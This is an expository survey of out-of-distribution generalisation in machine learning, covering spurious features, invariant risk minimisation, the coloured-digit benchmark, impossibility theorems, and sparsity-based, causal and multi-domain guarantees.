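# Out-of-distribution generalisation and the difficulty of learning invariant predictors with deep networks

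## Environments, spurious signal and the goal of generalising to new distributions

Out-of-distribution generalisation is the ability of a machine-learning model to predict well on data that follow a different distribution from its training data. Classical learning theory deals mostly with the in-distribution case, where training and test examples come from the same source. Arjovsky (2019), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, gives the example of a translation system trained on United Nations documents. Good results on further UN documents, which are an in-distribution test, do not guarantee good results on sentences typed by ordinary users, which are an out-of-distribution test because their phrasing is looser and their word frequencies differ.

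The stock example in this field is a neural network (a model with many layers of adjustable numbers, fitted to examples) trained to tell photographs of cows from photographs of camels. In the version that Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) imagine in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, most of the cows stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts. The network reaches a low training error but fails on an easy picture of a cow on a sandy beach, because it has in effect learned to label green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels.

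Real classifiers fail in much the same way as the one in that thought experiment. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, submitted cow photographs to ClarifAI, a commercial image-recognition service. It labelled a cow in a pasture "cow" with 0.99 confidence, but for a cow on a beach its top five labels included "water", "beach" and "seashore" and not "cow". They then measured the effect with camera traps, which are motion-triggered cameras fixed at one spot, so the background hardly varies within a location. Their classifier, trained on ten locations in the American Southwest, misclassified 19% of new images from those locations and 41% of images from nine other locations in the region. The mix of species was similar in both groups, so it probably does not explain the gap. Cropping each image to a box around the animal cut the errors to 8% and 20%, but the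 error rate was still more than twice as high at the new locations. Scenery therefore cannot explain the whole gap, and lighting, camera type and camera angle also differ between locations.

### The goal

An environment is one source or condition of data collection, such as a country, a hospital, a camera or a year. (Many papers say "domain".) Each environment $e$ has its own joint distribution of inputs $X^e$ and labels $Y^e$. Given a loss function $\ell$, which puts a number on how bad a prediction is, the risk of a predictor $f$ in that environment is its expected loss there:

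$$R^e(f) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(X^e), Y^e)\big].$$

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. It pools the training data and looks for the predictor with the lowest average loss on the pool. The out-of-distribution goal is more demanding. The learner has data from a few training environments, $\mathcal{E}_{tr}$, and has to do well on a wider set, $\mathcal{E}_{all}$, most of which nobody has sampled. The usual measure of success is the worst-case risk,

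$$R^{OOD}(f) = \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{all}} R^e(f).$$

An average over environments, unlike a maximum, needs a probability for each one. Arjovsky doubts that knowledge of what might change often comes in that form, or that anyone could compute the integrals if it did. He concedes that an average is right when training and test environments are independent draws from a common pool and nothing more is known about them. ERM is then essentially the best available method for average performance. However, a single very noisy environment can dominate the maximum, and two predictors that do equally well in that environment get the same score even if one is much worse everywhere else.

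Whether this goal is achievable also depends on which environments $\mathcal{E}_{all}$ contains. If it contains every possible distribution, no predictor has a low worst-case risk, so any method has to assume that something stays fixed between the training environments and the new ones.

### What can shift, and what the learner has to go on

A joint distribution splits into two factors, $P(X, Y) = P(Y \mid X)\,P(X)$, and either or both can shift. In the camera-trap data, $P(X)$ shifts because a new site changes the background around a bobcat but not its label. This is called covariate shift. In other problems $P(Y \mid X)$ shifts, so the same input requires a different prediction in a different environment. Arjovsky and colleagues expect this mainly where the label does not come from the input, as when the input is an X-ray image and the label is a biopsy result. They expect $P(Y \mid X)$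 to be fairly stable where human annotators produce the label by looking at the image.

The cow example is less straightforward than it looks, because the animal's shape determines the label in every country. Given the whole photograph, $P(Y \mid X)$ therefore stays the same, and only the mix of photographs changes. The relation between the label and the background does vary. Arjovsky points out that, with unlimited data from a single, sufficiently varied environment, ordinary training would learn to use shape, which is always right, rather than background, which is right perhaps 90% of the time. The failure on beaches thus depends on limited data, whereas unlimited data would not prevent the failure in the coloured-digit task described below.

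Methods also differ in what data they get from the test environment. In domain adaptation, the learner gets some of this data in advance, usually inputs without labels, while in domain generalisation it gets none. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, consider domain generalisation closer to real prediction problems, where the differences between training and test data are unforeseen. The terms are not always used this way, and Beery and colleagues call their camera-trap problem domain adaptation although they train on no data from the new locations. The work on invariance belongs to domain generalisation, and instead of test data it uses knowledge of which environment each training example came from.

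### Why shuffling is costly

Standard practice discards that knowledge. The best-known case is MNIST, a set of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits that researchers have used as a test bed for decades. Its images came from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The machine-learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) recounts that NIST's original release drew its training and test data from two different populations, Census employees and high-school students. MNIST's makers mixed the two groups. According to *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges* (2025), they put 30,000 training images from each group into the new training set and took care that no writer appeared in both training and test data. No record linked MNIST's images to their writers until Yadav and Bottou, in *Cold Case* (2019), traced the images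 back to their NIST originals.

Arjovsky and colleagues describe shuffling data as "something that we do, not something that Nature does for us." Shuffling is reasonable if the aim is a test set that resembles the training set, but it discards information about how correlations differ between sources. Suppose that 80% of the cow pictures from one country have a green background, and 90% of those from another. Comparing the two sets shows that the link between cows and green backgrounds is strong but not constant. Pooling equal numbers from each gives 85%, the same figure as if both countries had been at 85%. Splitting the pool at random does not recover the difference, since each half again has about 85%.

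### The word "spurious"

Researchers call the green background a spurious feature, but they do not all mean the same thing by "spurious". In statistics, a spurious correlation is one without a causal link between the two variables. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of tides and the amount of light at night, which are correlated because the phase of the moon affects both. Changing the tide would not change the light, so the correlation is spurious, but it is stable and useful for prediction. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey, instead defines a spurious attribute as one that occurs together with the class in the data but is not predictive of it.

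Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, object that recent papers call any feature "spurious" if it correlates with the label without causing it. This includes features that the label itself causes, and a correlation between a cause and its effect is not spurious in the statistical sense. They use the term "environmental" features instead.

The objection is fair as a matter of vocabulary, but what matters for new environments is stability, which is a separate question from causal direction. Under the informal definition that Arjovsky and colleagues give, a feature is spurious if its relation to the label changes between environments, whether or not the label causes the feature, and invariant if that relation is the same in all the environments under consideration. The tide is therefore an invariant predictor of moonlight as long as the moon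 keeps driving both. Because the definition is relative to a set of environments, a feature whose relation to the label is the same in every training environment may still be spurious in the wider set.

### Where the idea of invariance comes from

The assumption that some relations stay fixed while others move has a precise form in causal modelling. A structural equation model is a list of assignments, one for each variable, that compute the variable from its direct causes and some independent noise. An intervention replaces one or more of the assignments and leaves the rest alone, and each intervention yields a new environment. Arjovsky uses this small model, in which every noise term has variance 1:

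$$X_1 \leftarrow \text{noise}, \qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + \text{noise}, \qquad X_2 \leftarrow \beta_e\,Y + \text{noise}.$$

Here $X_1$ causes the label $Y$, and $Y$ causes $X_2$. Only the coefficient $\beta_e$ differs between environments. Using $X_1$ as the prediction of $Y$ gives an expected squared error of 1 in every environment. The best coefficient for predicting $Y$ from $X_2$ alone is about 0.10 when $\beta_e = 10$ and about 0.05 when $\beta_e = 20$, a sign that this relationship may not hold in new environments. If the first coefficient is used when $\beta_e = -200$, the predictions have the wrong sign and are roughly twenty times too large in magnitude.

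According to *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning* (2023), the economist Trygve Haavelmo was the first to formalise, in 1944, the principle that a model that predicts a variable from its direct causes keeps working under interventions on any of the other variables. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, reversed the principle, using invariance to find the causes. Their method, invariant causal prediction, tests for every subset of the measured variables whether a regression of $Y$ on that subset has the same coefficients and the same residual noise in all environments. It discards the subsets that fail and returns the variables that appear in every remaining subset.

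If nobody has intervened on $Y$ itself, the true set of direct causes is invariant, so a test at the 5% level keeps it with probability at least 95%. The method returns the intersection of all sets that pass, which lies inside the true set whenever the true set passes. The output therefore includes a false cause at most 5% of the time, even if we don't know which variables the interventions affected. With only one environment, the empty set of variables also passes the test, so the intersection is empty and the method identifies no causes. Adding environments can only enlarge the set of causes that the data identify, while pooling them, as shuffling does, can only shrink it.

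For the linear case, *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (2018) shows that the causal coefficients minimise the worst-case squared error over a suitable class of perturbations. *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning* reports Meinshausen's proof that they are the only solution if the class contains interventions of any strength on every variable except $Y$. This is a strong condition, and a non-causal variable may still be worth using if the shifts are known to be mild.

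None of this transfers directly to photographs. The original method is linear, the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of variables, and it assumes variables that could plausibly be causes, which single pixels are not. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation (IRM) to avoid these limits by training a network to construct the invariant features itself.

### The coloured-digit task

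To test IRM, Arjovsky and colleagues built a task from MNIST in which the right and wrong features are known in advance. They first give each image a preliminary label: 0 for digits 0 to 4 and 1 for digits 5 to 9. They flip this label with probability 0.25 to get the final label. They then colour the image red if the final label is 1 and green if it is 0, but swap the colour with probability 20% in the first training environment, 10% in the second and 90% at test.

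In training, colour predicts the label correctly about 85% of the time and shape 75%. The 25% label flip makes the task hard. Without it, shape would be a perfect predictor, and ordinary training would learn to use it given enough data, as with the cows. But the flip makes colour the better single predictor in both training environments, so minimising training error alone favours colour. At test, a classifier that uses only colour is right 10% of the time, while one that uses only shape is still right 75% of the time.

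The task is unusual as well as artificial. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that it is the only one of the seven image datasets in their benchmark where the environment alters the true relation between image and label. In the other six, the environment changes the images.

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) simplifies the theory by replacing the images with two bits. The label $Y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The shape bit $X_1$ equals $Y$, flipped with probability $\alpha$, and the colour bit $X_2$ equals $Y$, flipped independently with probability $\beta_e$. The pair $(\alpha, \beta_e)$ therefore fully describes an environment. Here the label generates the shape, whereas in the image version the shape generates the label, but the joint distribution of the bits is the same because both labels are equally likely.

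| Environment | Shape noise $\alpha$ | Colour noise $\beta_e$ | Shape alone is right | Colour alone is right | Chance that $Y=+1$ when both bits are $+1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 75% | 80% | 92% |
| Training 2 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 75% | 90% | 96% |
| Test | 0.25 | 0.9 | 75% | 10% | 25% |

The last column follows from Bayes' rule. The best prediction for the same input is a confident $+1$ in training but $-1$ at test, so the relation between the full input and the label has shifted. The distribution of inputs has also shifted, since shape and colour agree in 65% and 70% of examples in the two training environments but in 30% of test examples. The chance that $Y=+1$ given the shape bit alone stays fixed, at 75% when that bit is $+1$ and 25% when it is $-1$.

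## Why no method works on every distribution, and what training and test data must share

The proof that no predictor has a low worst-case risk over every possible distribution takes only a few lines. Take a task with two labels, 0 and 1, and let the error of a predictor be the share of its predictions that are wrong. Let $f$ be any predictor, $D$ any joint distribution of inputs and labels, and $\neg D$ the distribution that yields the same inputs with every label flipped. Each prediction that is right under $D$ is wrong under $\neg D$, and the reverse also holds, so

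$$\mathrm{err}_D(f) + \mathrm{err}_{\neg D}(f) = 1.$$

One of the two errors is therefore at least one half, and so is the worst-case error over any set of environments that contains both distributions. A coin flip that ignores the input has an error of exactly one half everywhere, so no predictor has a better worst case. A deterministic predictor does worse because, as Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) point out in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, some environment may label every input with the opposite of the predictor's output, which gives an error of 1.

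The proof holds however $f$ was obtained. A larger network, a different objective or unlimited training data would lead to a different predictor, but its two errors would still sum to 1. Replacing the maximum with an average does not help if the average gives $D$ and $\neg D$ equal weight, because every predictor then has an average error of one half.

Excluding some of the flips from $\mathcal{E}_{all}$ avoids this impossibility. In the coloured-digit task, only the meaning of the colours flips. The errors of a colour-only classifier in the second training environment and at test still sum to 1, as in the proof, but the error of a shape-only classifier stays the same because no environment reverses the meaning of the shapes. Arjovsky concludes that no general out-of-distribution machine exists and that research in the field amounts to a search for assumptions. A useful assumption has to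 hold approximately in real problems and still be strong enough for some algorithm to exploit.

### Why more data from the same source do not help

A test environment with every label flipped is far-fetched, but a similar difficulty arises when the true labelling rule never changes. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, imagine a network that learns to tell cats from dogs from photographs whose top-left pixel always happens to be red. Let $x$ be 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog, and let $y$ be 0 if the pixel is red and 1 if it is yellow. The intended rule is $x$. The rule $x \oplus y$ (exclusive or, or XOR) gives the same answer as $x$ when the pixel is red and the opposite answer when it is yellow.

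Both rules fit every training photograph, and a network can represent one about as easily as the other. They always disagree on photographs with a yellow pixel. A million more photographs from the same source would not distinguish the rules, because the pixel would be red in every photograph. The support of a distribution is the set of inputs or feature values it can produce, and yellow pixels lie outside the support of the training data.

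Nobody expects a real classifier to swap cats and dogs because of one pixel, but it is hard to say why it wouldn't. Aaronson and colleagues trace the problem to the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who in 1946 described what he later called the new riddle of induction. Something is "grue" if it is green until 1 January 2030 and blue thereafter. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the same evidence supports two incompatible predictions about emeralds in 2031.

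Goodman argued that simplicity depends on vocabulary, in response to the objection that "green" is simpler than "grue" because "grue" involves an arbitrary date. If "bleen" means blue until 1 January 2030 and green thereafter, then speakers who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words would define "green" as "grue until 1 January 2030 and bleen thereafter", so to them "green" would involve the arbitrary date. Similarly, $x \oplus y$ is a simpler rule than $x$ in some parameterisations of the network. Therefore, even when the training distribution, the test distribution, the sample and the set of available rules are fixed, whether a learner generalises still depends on which rule it prefers among those that fit.

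### Impossibility theorems

Several groups have turned these observations into theorems. Aaronson and colleagues cite Ben-David, Lu, Luu and Pál's *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (2010) for the general statement that no guarantee is possible without some relationship between the training and test distributions. Later theorems show that even relationships that seem strong can be too weak to give a guarantee.

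Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, study the prediction of a number $Y$ from inputs $X$ when a hidden variable influences both. An outside variable $A$ also moves $X$ and has no other effect on $Y$. For instance, $A$ might be a tax, $X$ a price and $Y$ the quantity sold, with the state of the economy as the hidden influence. In one dimension the model is

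$$X = g(A) + \xi_X, \qquad Y = \beta X + \xi_Y,$$

where the hidden variable makes the two noise terms correlated. Suppose the learner knows that $Y$ depends linearly on $X$, but knows only that $g$ is continuous. The test environments set $A$ to values from a bounded range, part of which never occurred in training. Their Proposition 4.9 states that no predictor can then come close to the best achievable worst-case risk in all the models that fit the training data.

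The expected squared error of the predictor $bX$ when $A = a$ shows why:

$$(\beta - b)^2\big(g(a)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\xi_X)\big) + 2(\beta - b)\,\mathrm{Cov}(\xi_X, \xi_Y) + \mathrm{Var}(\xi_Y).$$

With the causal slope, $b = \beta$, the error is $\mathrm{Var}(\xi_Y)$ for every $a$. A small enough step away from $\beta$ in the right direction always lowers the error, because the middle term shrinks in proportion to the step and the first term in proportion to its square. The causal slope is therefore never optimal. But how small the step must be depends on $g(a)$ at values of $a$ that never occurred, which the training data do not determine. If $g(a)$ is large enough there, any given step away from $\beta$ leads to an arbitrarily large error.

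Their Proposition 4.2 describes a related failure in which $X$ is a multiple of the hidden variable in the test environments. The training data contain no information about that variable's scale, so even a learner that has recovered $\beta$ exactly cannot determine the best slope at test.

For classification, Ahuja and colleagues assume that an invertible linear map mixes invariant features $Z_{inv}$ and spurious features $Z_{spu}$ into the input. The label is 1 if the invariant features lie on one side of a hyperplane and 0 if they lie on the other, except that noise flips it with probability $q < 1/2$. The hyperplane and $q$ are the same in every environment, but the distribution of the features may change arbitrarily. Their Theorem 2 shows that if the invariant features in training are bounded and leave a gap around the hyperplane, every deterministic algorithm outputs a classifier whose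 error exceeds the noise level $q$ in some environment.

Suppose, for example, that there are two invariant features and the label, apart from noise, is 1 when $z_1 \geq 0$. In training, $z_1$ lies between 1 and 2 or between −2 and −1, and $z_2$ lies between −0.5 and 0.5. The rule "$z_1 + z_2 \geq 0$" agrees with the true rule on all the training data, but not at the point $(0.2, -0.5)$. Now suppose that all test points lie where the rules disagree. The labels under one rule are the flipped labels under the other, so any predictor's errors under the two rules sum to 1, and at least one of them is one half or more. The label-flip argument therefore applies within the region that the training data leave empty, and it shows that randomising the algorithm would not help.

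This result does not apply to linear regression. Ahuja and colleagues contrast their theorem with the original guarantee for IRM, which requires enough sufficiently different training environments but does not require overlap in support. The difference is plausible because a numerical label shows how far along a slope a point lies, rather than only which side of a boundary it is on, as a class label does.

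Ahuja and colleagues make success possible again by assuming that the invariant features take no values at test that they did not take in training. Deng and Jia (2022), in *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, argue that this is stronger than necessary and instead assume that every linear classifier of the invariant features that is optimal on the training mixture is also optimal in each test environment. In the example above, suppose the test environment has $z_1$ between 3 and 4 or between −4 and −3, and $z_2$ between −1 and 1. These values lie entirely outside the training support, but far enough from the boundary that every linear rule that separates the training classes also separates them. New values in the gap between the training classes would be a problem, because these rules can disagree there.

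The weaker assumption is an improvement, but it comes close to assuming the conclusion. Under it, whatever fits the training data will also fit the test data once the learner has isolated the invariant features. Even full overlap does not solve the separate problem of isolating them. Deng and Jia construct a case in which the invariant feature takes the same six values in every environment, while a spurious feature also separates the classes perfectly in training and then reverses at test. A classifier that uses only the spurious feature has no training error and is wrong on every test example. Their method handles such cases by adding information beyond ordinary labelled data, in the form of counterfactual inference.

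### Overlapping inputs

One option is to require the training data to cover whatever the test data contain. Suppose that the true labelling rule is the same in both, so that only the mix of inputs shifts. Aaronson and colleagues measure the overlap with a weight ratio from earlier work on domain adaptation,

$$\rho(\varepsilon) = \inf_{E:\; P_{test}(E) \,\geq\, \varepsilon} \frac{P_{train}(E)}{P_{test}(E)},$$

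where $E$ ranges over all sets of inputs with a probability of at least $\varepsilon$ at test. If photographs taken at night make up 20% of the test data and 2% of the training data, then $\rho$ is at most 0.1.

A rule that errs on at least a share $\varepsilon$ of the test inputs therefore also errs on at least a share $\varepsilon\rho$ of the training inputs, so a learner whose error on the training distribution is below $\varepsilon\rho$ has a test error below $\varepsilon$. The number of examples this takes depends on the VC dimension $d$ of the set of available rules, which is the largest number of inputs that those rules can label in every possible way. Up to a constant and a logarithmic factor, $d/(\varepsilon\rho)$ examples are enough, compared with $d/\varepsilon$ when the training and test distributions are the same. With $\rho = 0.1$, the learner needs roughly ten times as many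 examples.

In the red-pixel case, yellow has probability 0 in training and 1 at test, so $\rho = 0$ and the guarantee disappears. Aaronson and colleagues find the same weakness in standard domain adaptation bounds, which include a term that measures how well the available rules can distinguish training inputs from test inputs. Here a rule can distinguish them perfectly using a single pixel, so the term takes its maximum value and the bound becomes uninformative, although the shift is trivial.

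With unlimited data, overlap in the support alone is enough, however small the ratio. Ahuja and colleagues prove this for their linear model under the same boundedness and separation conditions. If the training environments contain every combination of invariant and spurious feature values that can occur at test, ordinary training reaches the minimum error $q$ in every environment. Some classifiers that achieve this use spurious features, but this does no harm because they already classify every possible combination correctly.

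Overlap does not help if the labelling rule changes, as it does in the two-bit version of the coloured-digit task. Shape and colour disagree in 32.5% of the pooled training examples and 70% of the test examples, so $\rho$ is about 0.46. Ordinary training still fails despite this ample overlap.

Training data alone cannot confirm overlap, because the ratio also depends on the test distribution. Unlabelled test inputs would allow a partial check. Exact overlap is implausible for whole photographs, because a new camera or site changes almost every pixel.

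### The same distribution on a few features

Most of those changed pixels ought to be irrelevant to the label. Aaronson and colleagues build on this by assuming that the input consists of $n$ distinct features and that the true rule $f$ depends on at most $k$ of them. The learner also considers only rules that use at most $k$ features. Let $h$ be a rule that fits all the training data, and let $A$ be the set of features that $f$ or $h$ uses, at most $2k$ in total. If the features in $A$ have the same joint distribution in training and at test, then with high probability $h$ has a test error of at most $\varepsilon$, provided the number of training examples is of order

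$$\frac{d + k \log n}{\varepsilon},$$

up to a constant and a further logarithm. Here $d$ is the VC dimension of the available rules on any fixed choice of $k$ features. All the other features may change in any way whatsoever.

The proof uses the fact that there are at most $n^k$ ways to choose the features, so searching through them adds a term of order $k \log n$ to the VC dimension. Ordinary learning theory then gives a low error on the training distribution. Neither $f$ nor $h$ depends on anything outside $A$, so they disagree with the same probability under any distribution that matches the training distribution on $A$.

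With $k = 10$ and a million features, $k \log n$ is about 138, using natural logarithms. If $d = 20$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the formula gives $(20 + 138)/0.01$, or about 16,000 examples before constants and the further logarithm. Doubling the number of features adds only about 700 examples. By comparison, linear classifiers that may use all million features have a VC dimension of a million and one, which leads to about 100 million examples.

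Training and test data must agree on the features that the learned rule uses, as well as those that $f$ uses. Suppose that $f(x) = x_1$ and that $x_2$ is 0 throughout training. The rule $h(x) = x_1 \oplus x_2$ fits the training data perfectly, but if $x_2$ is 1 throughout testing, it is always wrong, even though the distribution of $x_1$ has not changed. Two rules that fit the training data equally well can therefore be accurate on different sets of test distributions.

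Sparsity can exclude "grue" when the two features are time and type of gemstone. "Emeralds are green" uses one feature and "emeralds are grue" uses two, so a learner restricted to $k = 1$ has to choose "green". But Goodman's objection also applies to the choice of features. If we replace the type of gemstone with a feature that equals the type before 2030 and its opposite afterwards, "grue" needs one feature and "green" needs two. Aaronson and colleagues accept that the result depends on the choice of features, and they assume that the world comes to a learner through distinguished ones, such as visual and auditory channels.

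They also prove a version in which the rules depend on a $k$-dimensional linear subspace of the input instead of on $k$ of its coordinates, so the result does not depend on the choice of axes. This suits neural networks better, because their first layer usually mixes all the coordinates. But the search term grows much faster, in proportion to $n$ instead of $\log n$. They show that this linear growth is unavoidable, because even one-dimensional subspaces with a simple threshold include all linear classifiers through the origin.

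When no available rule is perfect, the bound on the test error becomes $(\mathrm{opt} + \lambda)/r + \varepsilon$. Here opt is the lowest training error any rule can achieve, $\lambda$ is the lowest sum of training and test error any single rule can achieve, and $r$ is a lower bound on the weight ratio for the features in $A$. In the two-bit coloured-digit task, opt is 0.15, $\lambda$ is 0.5 and $r$ is about 0.46, so the bound exceeds 1 and is uninformative, since no error rate can be higher than 1.

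Aaronson and colleagues illustrate the idea with US census data from 2024. They predicted whether a person earns more than \$50,000, training on about 81,000 Californians and testing on about 59,000 Texans. They used logistic regression with a penalty that sets many weights exactly to zero, and varied the penalty to get models of different sparsity. Each accuracy they report is the unweighted mean of the accuracies on the two classes.

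| Columns in use (of 711) | Accuracy on held-out Californians | Accuracy on Texans |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 311 | 87.7% | 86.5% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

The densest models do fine in California but lose about ten points in Texas. The drop begins at about the sparsity level where the models start to use columns whose distributions differ strongly between the two states. Aaronson and colleagues call this an association because they measured the columns one at a time and do not know which features the true rule uses. Part of the effect may come from the encoding, because columns for categories found only in California are zero for every Texan.

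After training, one can partly check the condition by listing the features that a sparse model uses and asking whether their distribution is likely to stay the same elsewhere. The test distribution and the features of the true rule remain unknown.

### A fixed mechanism for the label

The two guarantees so far need the distribution of the relevant inputs to stay put, or at least to overlap. Causal assumptions allow it to move much further. In the framework of Christiansen and colleagues, $Y = f(X) + \xi_Y$, where $f$ is the causal function and a hidden variable may influence both $X$ and the noise. Each environment changes how $X$ arises and leaves the equation for $Y$ alone. The risk of any predictor $h$ in such an environment is

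$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(X) - h(X))^2\big] + \mathrm{Var}(\xi_Y) + 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\xi_Y\,(f(X) - h(X))\big].$$

Setting $h = f$ gives a risk of $\mathrm{Var}(\xi_Y)$ in every environment. Suppose at least one environment makes $X$ independent of the hidden variable, as a randomised experiment would. The last term is then zero in that environment, so every predictor has a risk of at least $\mathrm{Var}(\xi_Y)$ there. The causal function therefore has the lowest possible worst-case risk, however far the inputs move in the other environments.

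The function $f$ can be optimal but not learnable. If $X$ stays within its training support, the learner only has to recover $f$ on that support. Even this can be impossible, for example when there is one input, a linear relation, Gaussian noise, a hidden variable and nothing like the tax in the earlier example. If $X$ leaves the support, the learner also has to know that the values of $f$ on the support determine $f$ everywhere else. Linear functions have this property, and so do smooth functions that continue as straight lines beyond the data.

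Assuming that $f$ is continuous is not enough to guarantee good predictions outside the training support. In Proposition 4.7 of Christiansen and colleagues, $f$ can be any continuous function and the test inputs cover some region outside that support. Then, for any predictor and any amount, however large, there is a model that fits the training data exactly and in which the predictor's worst-case risk exceeds the best achievable one by that amount. This is a numerical version of the riddle of "grue". Large networks can approximate a very wide range of continuous functions, so the result is relevant to them unless something else restricts how they extrapolate.

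Limiting the slope of the functions considered gives an intermediate result. Suppose that no function has a slope above $L$ and that no test input lies further than $\delta$ from the training support. Two functions that agree on the support can then differ by at most $2L\delta$ at test. If every test environment makes $X$ independent of the hidden variable, the excess in worst-case squared error is at most $4L^2\delta^2$. With $L = 1$, this bound is 0.04 when $\delta = 0.1$ and 4 when $\delta = 1$. Christiansen and colleagues see data augmentation, which adds rotated, cropped or recoloured copies of images, as a way to enlarge the support and so reduce $\delta$.

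The approach fails if an environment changes the equation for $Y$, for example because hospitals adopt a new definition of a disease. The invariance tests of Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen can detect such a change between training environments, but finding no change there does not show that the equation stays the same in environments without data.

### Environments drawn from a common source

Another approach makes no assumption about mechanisms. It treats training and test environments as independent draws from one distribution, as ordinary learning theory treats examples. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) take this approach in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* and also assume that some available rule has a reasonably low error in all environments. The learner picks the rule whose highest error over the training environments is lowest. The goal is an error of at most $\tau$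 in all but a small share $\gamma$ of new environments.

Ordinary training on the pooled data can miss this goal. Suppose one rule has an error of 0.3 in every environment, while another has an error of 0 in half of them and 0.5 in the rest. The second rule has the lower average error, 0.25, so ordinary training picks it, although it is no better than a coin flip in half the environments.

How many environments the learner needs depends on what Dwork and colleagues call the domain shattering dimension, $s$. It is the size of the largest set of environments that the available rules can split in every possible way: for each subset, some rule has an error below $\tau - \alpha$ in every environment of that subset and above $\tau$ in all the others, for a chosen margin $\alpha$. If $s$ is large, good results in some environments reveal little about the rest. If all environments are similar by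 a suitable measure, $s$ is 1. With $N$ training environments, the share of new environments with an error above $\tau$ is at most of order

$$\frac{s \log^2 N + \log(1/\delta)}{N},$$

where $\delta$ is the probability that the guarantee fails. This requires that some rule stay below $\tau$ everywhere by slightly more than the margin.

Dwork and colleagues also prove a lower bound that matches apart from the $\log^2 N$, for a slightly larger family of environments and a somewhat stricter error threshold. For each of the $s$ environments, the proof adds a twin that mixes examples every rule gets right with examples from the original whose labels are flipped. With $\tau = 0.3$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, every rule has an error of at least 22% in at least one of the two. A learner that has seen neither cannot know which one exists, so it has to guess which rule to choose.

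Suppose that $s = 10$ and that the learner may fail in 5% of new environments. Ignoring constants and $\delta$, the lower bound requires about 200 training environments, and the upper bound gives a guarantee only at around 20,000. The camera-trap experiment in the previous section had only ten training locations. However, $s$ is at most of order $d \log(1/\alpha)$, so any set of rules with a finite VC dimension is learnable in this sense given enough environments.

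The assumption of a common source fails if, for example, the training hospitals are all large teaching hospitals and the new one is a village clinic. Training data do not show whether a future environment comes from the same source. If it does, environments held out from training are a fair test of the rule, but a handful of them gives only a rough estimate of how often it will fail.

### Environments chosen by an adversary

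*Rural Readiness* (Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu, 2026) uses the village clinic as its motivating case. It drops the assumption that all environments come from a common source and lets an adversary choose both the training environments and the new one. No method can then guarantee low error in the new environment. If all the training hospitals serve identical populations and the new population is very different, the training data give little reason to expect that anything a model learns from them will carry over.

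They weaken the goal. They assume that some available rule has an error of at most $\alpha$ in each of the $N$ training environments, and they exclude every rule whose error exceeds some $\beta > \alpha$ in any of these environments. The training data provide no basis for choosing among the remaining rules, so the learner only has to do about as well in the new environment as the worst of them. This guarantee is strong if the training environments are informative enough that all the remaining rules do well in the new environment, and empty otherwise.

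Up to logarithms, the number of labelled training examples this requires is

$$\frac{\beta}{(\beta - \alpha)^2} \cdot N d.$$

The product $Nd$ is surprisingly large, because finding one rule that does well in $N$ known environments takes a number of examples that grows only as $N + d$. If a rule can be kept despite failing in a small share $\gamma$ of the training environments, $1/\gamma$ replaces $N$ in the product, which falls sharply. With $\alpha = 0.05$, $\beta = 0.1$, $d = 100$ and $N = 100$, allowing no failures requires about 400,000 examples, ignoring constants and logarithms, while allowing failures in a share $\gamma = 0.1$ requires about 40,000. However, allowing failures leaves a larger set of rules, and the worst of them may do worse in the new environment.

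In the setting with a common source, the same technique lowers the number of labelled examples needed, and the total no longer grows with the number of environments. The number of environments must still grow with the domain shattering dimension. *Rural Readiness* also shows that a small labelled sample from the new environment does not reduce the worst-case number of training examples needed. The sample helps only once it reaches about $d/\varepsilon^2$ examples, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted shortfall, and by then the learner could do without the training environments.

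Unlike the assumptions in the earlier sections, this one concerns only the training environments, so the learner can check it. The learner still doesn't know whether the guarantee is vacuous. Unlabelled inputs from the new environment would give a hint. If two surviving predictors disagree on 40% of these inputs, at least one predictor has an error of 20% or more, because at least one of them must be wrong on each input where they disagree.

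Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, claims a more favourable trade-off, in which each environment needs fewer examples as the number of environments grows. The central theorem does not hold as stated. It implies that, with enough data, a single rule fitted to the pooled data does almost as well in the training environments as a separate best rule for each. Two environments with the same inputs and opposite labels are a counterexample, because any one rule has an average error of one half across them, while the separate rules make no errors. The proof wrongly assumes that the pooled rule's training error is no higher than that of the separately fitted rules, when it is at least as high.

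### Familiar parts in new combinations

A cow on a beach differs from a yellow pixel in that the training data may well contain both cows and beaches. Each part then lies within its training support but the combination does not, so the guarantee for full overlap in the linear model of Ahuja and colleagues does not apply.

Even when the training data includes every value of each feature, it does not determine the labels of new combinations without a further assumption. Suppose two features each take the values 0 and 1, and the training data contains the pairs (0,0), (0,1) and (1,0) with labels 0, 1 and 1. The rules "at least one feature is 1" and "exactly one feature is 1" both fit this data. They disagree on the missing pair (1,1), and no amount of data on the other three pairs can show which rule is correct.

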